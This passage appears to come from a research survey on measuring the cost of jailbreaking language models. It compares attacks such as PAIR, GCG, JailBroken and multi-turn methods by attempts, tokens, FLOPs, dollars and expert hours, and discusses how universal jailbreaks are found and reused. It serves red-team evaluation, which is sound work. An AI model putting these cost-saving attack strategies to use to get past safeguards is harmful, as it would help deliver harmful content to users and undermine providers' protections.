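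h(t) = P(T = t | T ≥ t).

Multiplying the chances of failure at each step gives the share of goals still unreached, as it does for an attacker who learns between conversations. A step can be a turn, an attempt or any other unit. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) applies this method to rounds of conversation, but it studies a model's first wrong answer under pressure rather than a jailbreak. Topol (2026) uses the method to model the "time-to-jailbreak" of three language models and describes the work as preliminary.

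The AutoDAN-Turbo results above are detailed enough to estimate the hazard. The next table gives the constant chance of success per attempt that would produce the measured successes in each part of the test.

| Target | Attempts 1–3 | Attempts 4–5 | Attempts 6–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31% | 25% | 13% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, defended | 4% | 6% | 5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 32% | 22% | 26% |
| Qwen3-8B, defended | 2% | 2% | 2% |

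The hazard hardly changes on the defended models, so nothing suggests that the attack was running out of reachable goals when the test stopped. The cap also has little effect on attempts per success for the defended Qwen3-8B here, with about 50 at a cap of 3 and 55 at a cap of 10. On the undefended Llama-3.1-8B, the hazard falls by more than half, as it does when easy goals drop out first, although the last figure is based on only 22 goals.

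The hazard, which is the chance that a run succeeds on its next turn if it hasn't already, can also rise during a run. A multi-turn attack that opens with harmless messages has almost no chance of success in its first turns, so it could look ineffective under a cap of three turns. Raising the cap to eight could then lower its cost per success considerably.

*Adaptive Adversaries* tests AI agents in 21 scenarios against an attacker model that sees the agent's earlier responses and changes its approach. The agent treats each message as a new interaction. The attack success rate is 0% to 1% if only the attacker's first turn counts, and 8.3% to 19.0% with 15 rounds. A constant hazard (the chance of success per round) of 0.6% to 1.4% would produce the same rise, so extra tries could explain much of it, as with *AutoAdv*, though the attacker's adaptation may have helped too.

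Knowing when successes occurred is not enough to calculate the hazard. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that successes come early and concludes that further iterations bring diminishing returns. With TAP, 247 of the 477 successes against Fable 5 came at the first step, as did 364 of the 670 against Fable 5.1. But successes become rarer even with a constant hazard, because fewer goals remain at each step. In runs of three or more steps, a constant hazard would have to be at least about 40% for more than half the successes to come at the first step, and the attack would then succeed in most of its runs. If TAP failed in most of its runs, the hazard must have fallen from step to step, and the study's conclusion holds.

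#### Runs that stop at different points

*Helpful to a Fault* (2026), which tests AI agents over several turns and in several languages, estimates survival with the Kaplan–Meier formula. For each number of attack strategies s, let nₛ be the number of goals still in the test and dₛ the number that the attack reaches with strategy s. The estimated share still unreached after s strategies is

(1 − d₁/n₁)(1 − d₂/n₂)…(1 − dₛ/nₛ).

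If every unsuccessful run stops at the same cap, this equals one minus the ordinary success rate, so the formula adds nothing to the success curve. It helps when runs stop at different points, for example because a connection fails or the money runs out. Suppose an attack reaches two of ten goals on its first attempt, and a technical fault then ends the runs for four others. On the second attempt, it reaches one of the remaining four. The simple success rate is 3 out of 10, or 30%. The formula gives 1 − 0.8 × 0.75, or 40%, because it leaves the four interrupted runs out of the second attempt's success rate.

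This correction is valid only if the reason for stopping is unrelated to the attack's chance of success. If a provider blocks accounts when a conversation is close to producing harmful content, the interrupted runs are the ones most likely to have succeeded, and the formula gives too low a figure.

### Lower bounds on the time to an unsafe reply

*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for predicting a lower bound on how many replies a prompt can receive before one is unsafe. At a coverage level of 90%, the first unsafe reply should come no earlier than the bound for at least 90% of new prompts.

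The researchers first train a model to predict from a prompt's text how soon an unsafe reply is likely. These predictions can be badly wrong, so the researchers then check them on other prompts. For each of these, they choose at random whether to generate replies up to a predicted limit or to generate none. They count how often an unsafe reply came before the proposed bound, and pick the highest bounds for which this happens at most 10% of the time. A prompt that had a one-in-four chance of selection counts four times, to stand in for similar prompts that they skipped.

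Stopping a run halfway is often a worse use of the budget than completing it or not starting it. If the limit being tested is 100 replies, 60 safe replies do not show whether any of the remaining 40 would have been unsafe.

Large weights make the result less reliable, so Davidov and colleagues choose selection chances that minimize the average weight within the testing budget. As long as no chance reaches 100%, each is proportional to 1/√f, where f is the length of a full run. A prompt that needs 400 replies is half as likely to be selected as one that needs 100, but its run is four times as long, so it receives twice as many replies on average.

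The guarantee holds for any language model, even if the prediction model is inaccurate. It also allows each reply to depend on the previous ones, as when an attack learns from earlier replies. But the guaranteed level is below the 90% target by a margin that grows with the largest weight. With about 19,900 prompts for calibration, a largest weight of 10 and a 5% chance that the guarantee fails, the margin is about 18 percentage points.

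In practice the method did much better than this worst case. Davidov and colleagues tested it on Llama 3.2 1B with prompts from a collection of 99,442 sentences. They gave the model half of each sentence to complete, and a classifier labelled the completions as toxic or not. Coverage stayed close to 90% at every testing budget they tried. Without calibration, the bounds were lower than necessary. A simpler way of dividing the budget gave invalid bounds when the budget was small.

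These results concern ordinary sampling from a very small model, with no attacker. The 90% applies to prompts as a whole, so a developer cannot assume that 90% of the highest bounds hold. The guarantee may also fail if users start sending different kinds of prompts. The tester has to fix the limit for each prompt before sampling begins, because extending a run when the replies look promising would invalidate the calibration.

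### The tester's budget and the attacker's budget

The budget in this method limits how much work the tester does to measure a model's robustness, while an attacker's budget is part of the claim about robustness. If the bound is 100 replies per prompt and the tester selects a quarter of the prompts, the test takes at most 25 replies per prompt on average, but its conclusion applies to an attacker who can generate 100. The two budgets are easy to confuse in an ordinary test because the tester often sets the cap according to the resources available for testing and then reports it as the attacker's limit.

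The tester's total budget can also be larger than the budget a method optimises. The method of Davidov and colleagues optimises only the budget for the calibration stage. In their experiment with real prompts, they generated about 30 million replies, and used about 25 million of these to train the prediction model (500 replies for each of almost 50,000 prompts).

Feldman and Romano extended this line of work to multi-turn attacks in *How Many Iterations to Jailbreak?* (2026), using a dynamically allocated testing budget. Lotan and colleagues then developed PROBE, a version for tasks that arrive one at a time, which gives an upper bound on the number of interactions an agent will need to succeed. In security, a lower bound is a claim that an attacker will need at least a certain amount of effort, and an upper bound is a claim that a certain amount will probably be enough.

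Before each task, PROBE sets a bound and a probability of running the agent that far. After each task, it carries over any unused budget and raises later bounds if the agent failed to finish within the bound, or lowers them if it finished in time. When PROBE does not run a task, it uses an estimate of the chance that the bound was too low, and it corrects for errors in that estimate on the tasks it does run.

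Lotan and colleagues tested PROBE on software repairs, medical document searches and instruction following, none of which are attacks. On the first two, coverage was close to the 90% target, and the bounds were lower, and therefore more useful, than those from a simpler calibrated method. Uncalibrated predictions were too low too often. The formal guarantee is again much weaker than the results. After 1,000 tasks, each with at least a one-in-ten chance of a full run, one term in the proof by itself subtracts about 25 percentage points from the 90%. The guarantee also assumes that the judge makes no mistakes.

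Lotan and colleagues suggest that an organisation could continue only a selection of its employees' unfinished agent runs in a safe environment. A red team could do the same with its censored runs. Suppose an attack capped at 10 attempts per goal reaches 20 of 120 goals. Continuing all 100 failed runs to 100 attempts each would take up to 9,000 more attempts, while continuing a random 25 would take at most 2,250. If five of the 25 succeed, the best estimate is that 20 of the 100 would have, which puts the success rate after 100 attempts at 40 out of 120, or 33%. This estimate is rough because the sample is small, and the true number of successes could be anywhere from about 7 to 41 of the 100. It still gives the tester evidence about an attacker with ten times the original budget.

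## Tokens, computation and money

A limit on calls counts every call equally, but later calls in a conversation take more computation because each one resends the history, which the target has to process again. Tokens, computation and money all reflect this increase to some degree, but they can rank the same attacks differently.

### How the cost of a conversation grows

Suppose each exchange, meaning one message and its reply, contains m tokens. At turn t, the target handles the t − 1 earlier exchanges and the current one, or tm tokens. A conversation of T turns therefore takes

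m + 2m + … + Tm = mT(T + 1)/2

tokens, while T separate messages take only mT. At 400 tokens per exchange, a ten-turn conversation takes 22,000 tokens and ten separate messages take 4,000. A 20-turn conversation takes 84,000, almost four times as many as the ten-turn one.

Counting tokens instead of calls makes conversations compare less favorably with repeated single messages. In the earlier invented example, one six-call conversation succeeded 35% of the time and six single messages succeeded 39% of the time. At 400 tokens per exchange, the conversation takes 8,400 tokens because each call processes the earlier exchanges again. The same number of tokens would cover 21 single messages, which would succeed 83% of the time under the same assumptions of equal difficulty and independent tries.

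In the invented log of 12 calls, conversation A has calls at turns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5, and conversation B has calls at turns 1, 2, 3, 3 and 4. With 100-token messages and 300-token replies, A uses 10,000 tokens and B uses 5,200, for a total of 15,200. Using the same message and reply lengths, 12 single-turn conversations would use 4,800. The other 10,400 tokens are history that the attacker sent again. Real refusals are often shorter than 300 tokens, which would lower the total slightly.

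Counting tokens instead of calls also narrows the gap between restarting and rolling back after a refusal. If the refusal comes at turn 5, a restart takes five times as many calls as a rollback but only three times as many tokens (6,000 compared with 2,000). With 20 calls, an attacker could hold one 20-turn conversation using 84,000 tokens or four five-turn conversations using 24,000 in total. Attackers therefore have reason to keep conversations short and restart under a token cap, but to prolong them when the number of conversations is capped.

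### What caching changes

Providers can avoid much of the repeated work by caching. A model computes an internal state for each token it reads. According to OpenAI's caching guide, the cache stores these states, so when a new request begins with the same text as an earlier one, the model has to process only what comes after that text. A rollback leaves the earlier exchanges unchanged and can still use the cache. A restart can reuse only the opening text that both conversations share, such as the operator's standing instructions.

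Caching does not lower the price in proportion to the computation it saves. On most Claude models, Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal input price to read a cached token, but 1.25 times the normal price to store one for five minutes and twice the normal price to store one for an hour. The table applies the five-minute rates to the ten-turn conversation above and gives prices as multiples of the normal price of one input token. The figures assume that caching works from the first turn, that the model reads each reply again as input before storing it, and that an output token costs five times as much as an input token.

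| Measure | One ten-turn conversation | Ten separate messages | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens processed, no caching | 22,000 | 4,000 | 5.5 |
| Tokens processed, with caching | 6,700 | 4,000 | 1.7 |
| Price, no caching | 34,000 | 16,000 | 2.1 |
| Price, with caching | 21,155 | 16,000 | 1.3 |

The conversation takes 5.5 times as many tokens as the separate messages but costs only about twice as much, or 1.3 times as much with caching. The attacker sending separate messages leaves caching off because there is no history to reuse. The price gap is smaller than the token gap because the replies are the same length and cost 15,000 units in both cases.

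Actual savings are less predictable. DigitalOcean's *How to Use Prompt Caching in Serverless Inference* explains that caching for OpenAI models applies only to prompts of at least 1,024 tokens, and even then the provider does not guarantee it. At most five of the 12 requests in the invented log are that long. From GPT-6.2 onwards, OpenAI also charges the full rate for certain instructions on every request, even if the developer repeats them word for word.

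The price also depends on the customer's contract. Microsoft's *prompt caching* documentation describes a discount on cached tokens for standard customers and a discount of up to 100% for those who reserve capacity. Two attackers could therefore pay different amounts for the same attack with the same token count. Their success rates would not differ as a result, because caching does not change the replies.

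The same token budget can cost a very different amount when it is carried over from one model to another. In a developer's six-turn test, posted on OpenAI's forum as *GPT-5.6 Luna costs ~96% more than GPT-5.4 mini*, Luna used 3% fewer input tokens and 29% fewer output tokens than the older model, but the estimated cost rose from $0.033 to $0.065. The developer attributes the increase to charges for storing tokens in the cache, which applied to about 70% of Luna's input. The two models' list prices also differ, so the test does not isolate the effect of caching.

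### Computation as a common unit

Ehghaghi and colleagues measure an attack in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual additions and multiplications that a computer performs. For a model with N parameters (the numbers it learned in training), processing L tokens takes about

C ≈ 2NL

A forward pass takes about two floating-point operations (FLOPs) per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. An 8-billion-parameter model therefore needs about 4.8 trillion FLOPs (4.8 TFLOPs) for 300 tokens. Some attacks also need a backward pass, which calculates how changes to the prompt would affect the reply and takes roughly twice as much computation as the forward pass.

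They apply this to three attacks and add up the work of every model involved at each step.

| Attack | How it works | Computation counted at each step |
|---|---|---|
| JailBroken | Puts the request into one of several fixed templates, chosen at random | Target's reply, judge |
| PAIR | An attacker model rewrites the prompt after each failure | Target's reply, judge, 7-billion-parameter attacker model |
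| GCG | Searches for a string of characters to add to the request | Target's reply, judge, 128 candidate strings and a backward pass on the target |

Under a limit on steps, one step of GCG would count the same as one step of JailBroken, although GCG runs the target model more than a hundred times between steps.

The judge's work counts as part of the attack. That is reasonable for PAIR, where the attacker model uses the verdict to write its next prompt. In JailBroken, however, the verdict only determines when to stop, and a real attacker could decide that by reading the replies.

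Ehghaghi and colleagues prefer FLOPs to elapsed time because the same attack can run far faster on different hardware or software without becoming any easier. They also argue that FLOPs can be converted to energy, processor hours or dollars by a fixed factor for each, so a ranking of attacks by FLOPs also holds for those measures. This works only if the same factor applies to every part of every attack. Someone who runs the attacker model on their own computer and buys the target's replies from a provider pays a different rate for each. Even on one machine, a model can process a prompt's tokens in parallel but has to generate a reply one token at a time, so the same number of FLOPs can take different amounts of time. The paper lists memory bandwidth, latency and parallel processing among the things that FLOPs may not reflect.

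### Risk–compute curves

To draw a risk–compute curve, the researchers run an attack with caps of up to ten steps. For each cap, they plot the share of goals reached against the average FLOPs used per goal. They count a successful run's steps only up to its first success, and a failed run's steps up to the cap.

Compute to 50% risk summarizes each curve. It is the average computation per goal at the smallest cap where the attack achieves at least half the goals. Dividing it by the success rate gives the computation per success, which is at most twice as high. The measure is somewhat coarse because the caps were 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 steps, so an attack that reaches 50% on its fifth step gets the figure for six.

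Average efficiency, another summary, measures success relative to computation over the whole curve. It is useful when an attack never achieves half the goals, because the compute needed to reach 50% risk is then infinite.

The table shows results for seven of the study's ten models on the 200 HarmBench goals, averaged over ten runs. The three Tulu3 models are successive training stages of one 8-billion-parameter model. SFT uses example answers, DPO uses preferences between answers, and RLVR uses rewards for answers that a program can check.

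| Target | Success within 10 steps: JailBroken | PAIR | GCG | TFLOPs to 50% risk: JailBroken | PAIR | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3-SFT | 50% | 42% | 31% | 52.4 | never | never |
| Tulu3-DPO | 67% | 75% | 52% | 40.9 | 79.9 | 521.2 |
| Tulu3-RLVR | 90% | 79% | 54% | 25.7 | 72.4 | 503.6 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 99% | 99% | 99% | 8.2 | 15.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94% | 97% | 73% | 22.8 | 38.9 | 399.7 |
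| Qwen3 4B | 86% | 98% | 36% | 21.2 | 31.3 | never |
| Qwen3 4B SafeRL | 83% | 75% | 67% | 24.5 | 44.8 | 189.0 |

On Tulu3-DPO, which attack is better depends on whether the budget is counted in steps or computation. PAIR reaches 75% of the goals within ten steps and JailBroken reaches 67%, but PAIR needs 79.9 TFLOPs to reach half the goals and JailBroken needs only 40.9. The same reversal occurs on Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B.

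The researchers repeated the test on JailbreakBench, a list of 100 goals that partly overlaps with HarmBench. On Tulu3-DPO, PAIR had a success rate of 74% and JailBroken 73%, but PAIR still needed more than twice the computation, 88.6 TFLOPs compared with 37.1. Some of PAIR's disadvantage comes from the choice of attacker model. A smaller one would take less computation per step, though it might also write worse prompts.

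Which of two targets is more robust can also depend on how much computation the attacker uses. Qwen3 4B SafeRL is a version of Qwen3 4B with extra safety training. Under PAIR, the original model is more robust at low computation, but the SafeRL version is more robust at high computation. Under GCG, the extra training made the model easier to attack at every level of computation. Averages over all goals hide further differences. Under JailBroken, an attacker needs about five times as much computation to reach 50% risk on harassment as on cybercrime against the SafeRL version.

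#### Larger targets and absolute figures

GCG needs 20 times as much computation on the largest Qwen2.5 model as on the smallest. The largest model has about 15 times as many parameters, so each token takes about 15 times as much computation. Most of the increase would therefore occur even if GCG needed the same number of steps on both models. GCG's success rate does fall from 99% to 73%, so the largest model is more resistant, but by much less than the increase in FLOPs suggests.

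An attacker can also save computation by running GCG on a small model and sending the resulting strings to a larger one. With strings from Qwen2.5 0.5B, the attack reached only 15% of the HarmBench goals on Qwen3 8B. Success levelled off after the first few steps, so more computation on the small model would probably not have helped much.

The paper's absolute figures are inconsistent. It gives the judge's average input as roughly 2,000 tokens, which would take about 32 TFLOPs per step on its 8-billion-parameter judge, but it reports a total of only 9.2 TFLOPs for JailBroken on an untuned version of Tulu3. A higher compute figure for the judge would probably narrow the relative gap between PAIR and JailBroken, since both use the judge once per step.

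#### Applying the measure to conversations

All three attacks are single-turn. Each step sends the target a new prompt with no history, and the formula for the target counts only the length of its reply. If the same formula were used for a multi-turn attack, it would not count the conversation history that the target has to read.

For the ten-turn conversation with 300-token replies, the total for an 8-billion-parameter target is 48 TFLOPs if the tester counts only the replies, 107 with caching, and 352 without caching. A FLOP figure for a multi-turn attack is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester explains how they counted the history. These totals leave out the attacker model and the judge. They also slightly understate the computation in long conversations, because 2NL ignores the work of relating each new token to all the earlier ones.

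FLOPs are a suitable measure for an attacker who runs an open model on their own hardware, because they supply all the computation. An outside attacker who targets a commercial model pays per token, pays for a subscription or pays nothing, and usually cannot calculate the FLOPs because the provider keeps the number of parameters secret.

### Tokens per conversation and per success

Token counts are easier to collect, and Rahman and colleagues report them for four multi-turn attacks. RED QUEEN hides the request in role-play scenarios, and earlier sections describe the other three. Tokens per success is the average number of tokens an attack uses for each success.

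| Attack | Tokens per conversation | Success rate | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| RED QUEEN | 29,500 | 54.2% | 54,400 |
| X-Teaming | 31,200 | 67.2% | 46,400 |
| GALA | 32,000 | 60.8% | 52,600 |
| ATTCK-R | 53,200 | 70.6% | 75,400 |

RED QUEEN uses the fewest tokens per conversation, but X-Teaming uses the fewest per success because it succeeds more often. ATTCK-R has the highest success rate and uses the most tokens per conversation and per success. Compared with X-Teaming, it uses 22,000 more tokens per conversation and reaches 3.4 more goals in every hundred, or roughly 650,000 extra tokens for each extra goal. That figure is very uncertain. Rahman and colleagues estimate that judge errors alone could shift a success rate by about 2.5 points, and they did not measure how much the results vary between runs. A 2.5-point shift would not remove X-Teaming's lead in tokens per success,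 but it could reverse the order of GALA and RED QUEEN.

The totals may also leave out the target. For ATTCK-R, the paper divides the 53,200 tokens among seven tasks:

| Task | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Planning the first message | 2,510 |
| Planning later messages | 18,700 |
| Updating notes on the conversation | 15,750 |
| Judging replies | 4,380 |
| Diagnosing a failed trial | 2,870 |
| Planning the next trial | 4,340 |
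| Updating the memory of tactics | 4,650 |

These add up to exactly 53,200, so the total excludes the tokens the target reads and writes. At 400 tokens per exchange, one full trial of eight turns would add 14,400 tokens, and the maximum of three trials would add 43,200. Planning and note-taking account for almost two thirds of the published total because the attacker model rereads the conversation at every turn. The attacker's token use therefore grows with the length of the conversation in the same way as the target's.

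"Per conversation" seems to mean the whole run at a goal, because ATTCK-R's breakdown includes work done only after a failed trial. If it meant a single trial, dividing the cost per conversation by a success rate that allows three trials would understate the cost per success.

The amount of computation per token also depends on the size of the model. Rahman and colleagues average their success rates over attacker models with 0.6, 8 and 32 billion parameters. By the 2NL formula, a token on the largest model takes more than 50 times as much computation as one on the smallest.

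### Dollars per attack

Testers can use prices to combine the costs of different models in one figure, provided that they include every model's cost. *AMT-X* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes a multi-turn attack and estimates that it cost $2.80 in total to run on six commercial and open models with seven goals each, or 42 attacks.

| Part of the attack | Total | Per attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash | $0.856 | $0.020 |
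| Targets | $1.945 | $0.046 |
| Both | $2.80 | $0.067 |

The targets account for 69% of the bill. The attack succeeded in 41 of the 42 cases on a lenient measure and in 33 on a strict one that requires complete and usable detail. The cost per success is about $0.07 on the lenient measure and $0.085 on the strict one. These figures come from the run with the highest strict success rate out of three. In the run with the lowest, 28 attacks met the strict measure, so the cost per strict success would be $0.10 if the total cost were the same.

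The bill leaves out the judges, three models that debate each verdict for two rounds. The attacker receives their scores during the conversation and uses them to choose its next step, so a real attacker would have to pay for similar judges, read the replies personally or manage without this feedback. When Kulshreshtha and colleagues included a single judge in their count of calls for SLIP, the count rose about fivefold, so the omitted cost could be large.

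The price of $0.067 also reflects how easy most of these targets were to break. Successful attacks took 2.7 turns on average, and half took no more than two. The one failed attack ran for 15 turns. Assuming equal-length exchanges and no caching, its target would have processed 40 times as many tokens as the target of a two-turn attack. If attacks on a target usually ran until the cap, the average price could be many times higher, even at the same price per token.

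### Comparing many attacks by tokens

*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses AI agents to turn published descriptions of attacks into working code. It reproduces 30 attacks and plots success rate against the average number of tokens per query. In this paper, "query" appears to mean one harmful request from the list of goals, not one call to the target.

PAIR, a single-turn attack, and GTA, a multi-turn attack based on game-theory scenarios, had high success rates but used many more tokens than most attacks. ReNeLLM, EquaCode and AIR achieved competitive success rates with far fewer. AIR is multi-turn and used fewer tokens than PAIR, so multi-turn attacks do not always use more tokens than single-turn ones. A short conversation with planned messages can take fewer tokens than a long series of rewrites by an attacker model.

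The number of calls would be a poor guide to these costs. ReNeLLM needed more attacker calls than PAIR in He and colleagues' tests, yet it was one of the cheaper attacks in Fang and colleagues' plot. The two studies used different settings, but the contrast is plausible because calls can vary greatly in length.

Fang and colleagues ran each attack with the settings from its original paper instead of giving all of them the same number of tokens. They wanted to reproduce the attacks faithfully, and a common limit could have changed how some of them work. The plot therefore has one point per attack and cannot show whether an attack that used few tokens would overtake one that used many if both could use the same number. That comparison would require a curve for each attack, like the ones Ehghaghi and colleagues drew for computation.

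The agents also used tokens to produce the attack code, an average of 3.86 million per attack in a sample of 12. Spread over 100 goals, that would add 38,600 tokens per goal, more than the 31,200 per conversation that X-Teaming used in Rahman and colleagues' test. But 3.24 million of the 3.86 million were cached. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, and ignoring the higher price of output, the bill would equal that for about 0.94 million full-price tokens, or 9,400 per goal.

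## Human working time and elapsed time

Counting tokens and dollars leaves out the work of the people who run an attack. Developers and government testers often describe that effort as a length of time, which can mean three things. Expert hours are the hours skilled people spend on the attack, added up over everyone involved. Elapsed time is the time from the start of the attack to its first success. Machine time is the hours processors run, added up over all the processors.

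Suppose two testers work together for three hours and then leave a program running on four processors, and the program succeeds twelve hours later. The attack took 6 hours of human working time, 15 hours of elapsed time and 48 hours of machine time. A tester could truthfully report any of these as the time it took to break the model.

### Parallel runs and rate limits

An attacker can shorten the elapsed time by making many calls at once. Suppose the attack needs N calls of s seconds each, the attacker makes w of them at a time, and the provider accepts at most R calls per second. The elapsed time is then roughly the larger of

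Ns/w and N/R.

An attacker making 12,000 calls of ten seconds each needs about 33 hours to make them one at a time, or 20 minutes to make them 100 at a time. A limit of one call per second would increase the 20 minutes to 3 hours and 20 minutes. The number of calls and the bill are the same in all three cases, and so are the expert hours if nobody waits for the program to finish.

Multi-turn attacks gain less from parallel runs because the attacker has to wait for each reply before sending the next message. At ten seconds per reply, an eight-turn conversation takes at least 80 seconds, however many processors the attacker has. If the attacker uses what they learn from each failed conversation in the next one, the conversations also have to run one after another.

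Parallel runs can increase the number of calls. Suppose each conversation has a 20% chance of success. An attacker who runs up to ten conversations one at a time, stopping at the first success, needs 4.5 on average. An attacker who starts all ten together has the same 89% chance of success but makes the calls for most or all of the ten. A cap on elapsed time therefore favours attackers who can run many conversations at once, while a cap on calls favours those who wait for each result.

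All three kinds of time appear in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for a family of models released in July 2026. OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of machine time, converted to hours on Nvidia's A100 chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which are single attacks that work across a whole class of harmful requests. Four private red-teaming organisations tested the safeguards for more than a month of elapsed time. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity requests, "often developed within hours".

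No fixed rate converts one of these figures into another. The 700,000 hours would take 80 years on one chip but less than three days on 10,000. A month of testing by four organisations could mean about 600 expert hours if each assigned one person, or 6,000 if each assigned ten.

The amount of time spent is also a poor guide to the result. OpenAI tried the best attack from its automated search on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that take hundreds of steps. The attack solved 10.0% of the tasks with the original safeguards on, and none after OpenAI improved the safeguards. The institute's jailbreaks took far less time and appeared to leave the model's hacking abilities intact. But while they worked, the institute's testers could see the exact policy wording, the reasoning of the model that screened replies, and the filters' verdicts. A real attacker would have none of this information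 and could need many more hours to find the same jailbreaks.

### A 40-fold difference in expert effort

The best-known measurement in expert hours comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute's red team looked for a universal jailbreak in two leading AI systems released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025. All the requests concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. Finding a jailbreak took an expert 10 minutes on the earlier system and over 7 hours on the later one, about 40 times as long.

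Success meant finding an attack that made the system comply with a large share of harmful requests its developer had trained it to refuse. The institute warns that compliance may not indicate risk, because the test did not check whether the answers were accurate or whether a novice could use them. A developer would need a further argument, called a safety case, to infer a level of risk from hours of effort.

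The testers found and applied a publicly known vulnerability for the earlier system, but had to develop a new attack for the later one. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, confirmed in a talk, *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), that improvements since the earlier model had raised the time from 10 minutes to 7 hours. Davies added that the team already knew the public attack it used. The report does not specify how much inside information the testers had about either system.

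The 10 minutes therefore leave out the time somebody else spent inventing the public attack. If the team had started from nothing, the earlier system might have taken hours too. If somebody had published a working attack on the later system the day before, that test might also have taken 10 minutes. The ratio fairly describes what an expert faced each time, given what was public. It is a less reliable measure of how much the safeguards themselves had improved, although the public attack presumably no longer worked on the later system.

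#### Providers and request types

Other comparisons by the same team give differences almost as large. The table shows the approximate times from the report and the talk.

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours | about 40 |
| One model, other harmful requests and biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours | 30 |
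| Recent models from different providers | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 |

Someone who tested the best-defended model only for biological misuse would conclude that jailbreaking had become slow and difficult, even though they could get other harmful content from it in 10 minutes. Davies gives this as a reason social media posts and companies' safety documents can support opposite conclusions about the same model.

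The institute does not name the two systems in its 40-fold comparison. If they came from different providers, part of the gap could reflect the companies' priorities rather than six months of progress. Davies attributes the improvement mainly to companies' investment in particular safeguards, such as separate filters, rather than to more capable models. That explanation fits the uneven results, since a filter for biological requests does not block other kinds of requests. For open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, the team needed about a fifteenth of the effort, according to the summary of the talk.

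#### The 2026 results

The institute's later results concern cybersecurity instead of biology. In its test of an OpenAI model released in April 2026, six hours of expert work produced a universal jailbreak. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI supplied, including in multi-turn tasks where the model acts as an agent. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version.

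The jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 that often took "hours" came three months later. The times of seven hours, six hours and "hours" come from tests of different models, request types and levels of access, so they don't show that progress had stopped. The testers may also have improved as quickly as the safeguards. Six hours is much longer than the 10 minutes Davies gave for requests outside biology, but Davies did not say whether those requests included cybersecurity.

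FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports a more favourable result for Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, with no universal jailbreak found at an estimated cost below $14,000. Seven hours of expert work would cost that much only at $2,000 an hour. Both results can still be right, because FAR.AI published its result after OpenAI had fixed the specific jailbreaks that the institute reported, and the institute had inside information that an ordinary attacker lacks.

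### What one team's hours can show

Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric", and part of the roughness is chance. Each of the two times in the 40-fold comparison comes from one search, and another search of the same system might have taken much longer or ended much sooner. A simple model gives an idea of how much luck could matter. Suppose that a search has the same chance of success in every minute, and that two systems are equally hard to break. The chance that one search takes at least r times as long as the other is

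2/(1 + r).

The chance that luck alone would produce a 42-fold gap (7 hours compared with 10 minutes) is about 5%, and for a tenfold gap it is 18%. Luck alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gap between the two systems, but it could more easily explain the gap between providers if each of those times also came from a single search. Luck probably matters less in practice than in this model, because experts try promising ideas first, and an expert who already knows a working attack hardly relies on luck.

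At least none of these times is censored, because the institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested.

Skill is harder to correct for. The institute expects that a novice would take far longer than an expert to develop an attack like the seven-hour one, but it gives no figure. A less experienced team would take longer to break the same system, making it look more robust, so a change of staff between two tests could be mistaken for a change in the safeguards.

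Knowledge of earlier models also shortens the search. OpenAI prefers outside testers who have worked on many of its launches because they bring techniques from that work to each new model, which makes them better at finding problems. The reported time does not include this earlier practice, and a newcomer would need longer.

Testers are also getting more help from software. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes an attack by the UK AI Security Institute on an unnamed system. After the system refused a request, the team used its own algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts until it got a detailed answer. In February 2026 the institute also introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A tester who spends one hour setting up such a program and lets it run for 40 hours has used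 one expert hour. Expert hours could fall from year to year even if every model became more robust, because machines took over more of the search. Comparisons over time are easier to interpret if testers report machine time and target calls alongside their own hours and run the same tools on an older model.

### Finding an attack and reusing it

The seven hours are the time taken to find an attack. An attacker who finds a universal jailbreak can reuse it, which spreads the search time over many requests, just as practice time was spread over many goals. If the search takes a fixed time F and each request takes a further time c, the average time per request over n requests is F/n + c. The table uses F = 420 minutes for a seven-hour search and assumes c = 1 minute.

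| Requests | Search time per request | Total time per request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 420 minutes | 421 minutes |
| 10 | 42 minutes | 43 minutes |
| 100 | 4.2 minutes | 5.2 minutes |
| 1,000 | 0.4 minutes | 1.4 minutes |

Someone who wants a single answer has to spend the whole seven hours on the search, but spread over 100 requests, it adds only about four minutes to each. The institute concentrates on universal jailbreaks for this reason. Davies explains that carrying out a harmful process can require many exchanges with a model, so a trick that works once is of little use.

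The best attack depends on n. Suppose the attacker could instead write a separate jailbreak for each request, taking 10 minutes each time. This would take less total time than the universal jailbreak for fewer than 47 requests, and more for 47 or above. Measuring only the time to the first harmful answer would always make separate jailbreaks look faster.

A reused attack does not always succeed. If it works on only 10 of 100 requests, each successful answer takes 52 minutes instead of 5.2.

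The provider can also limit n. OpenAI reproduces the jailbreaks that testers report, changes its safeguards and tests again. If the provider blocks an attack after 20 requests, the search adds 21 minutes to each of them, and the attacker has to begin a new search. Quick detection can therefore increase the attacker's time per request even if finding the next jailbreak takes no longer than before. The provider cannot limit n for open-weight models because it does not host the copies that attackers use, so one successful search can serve any number of requests.

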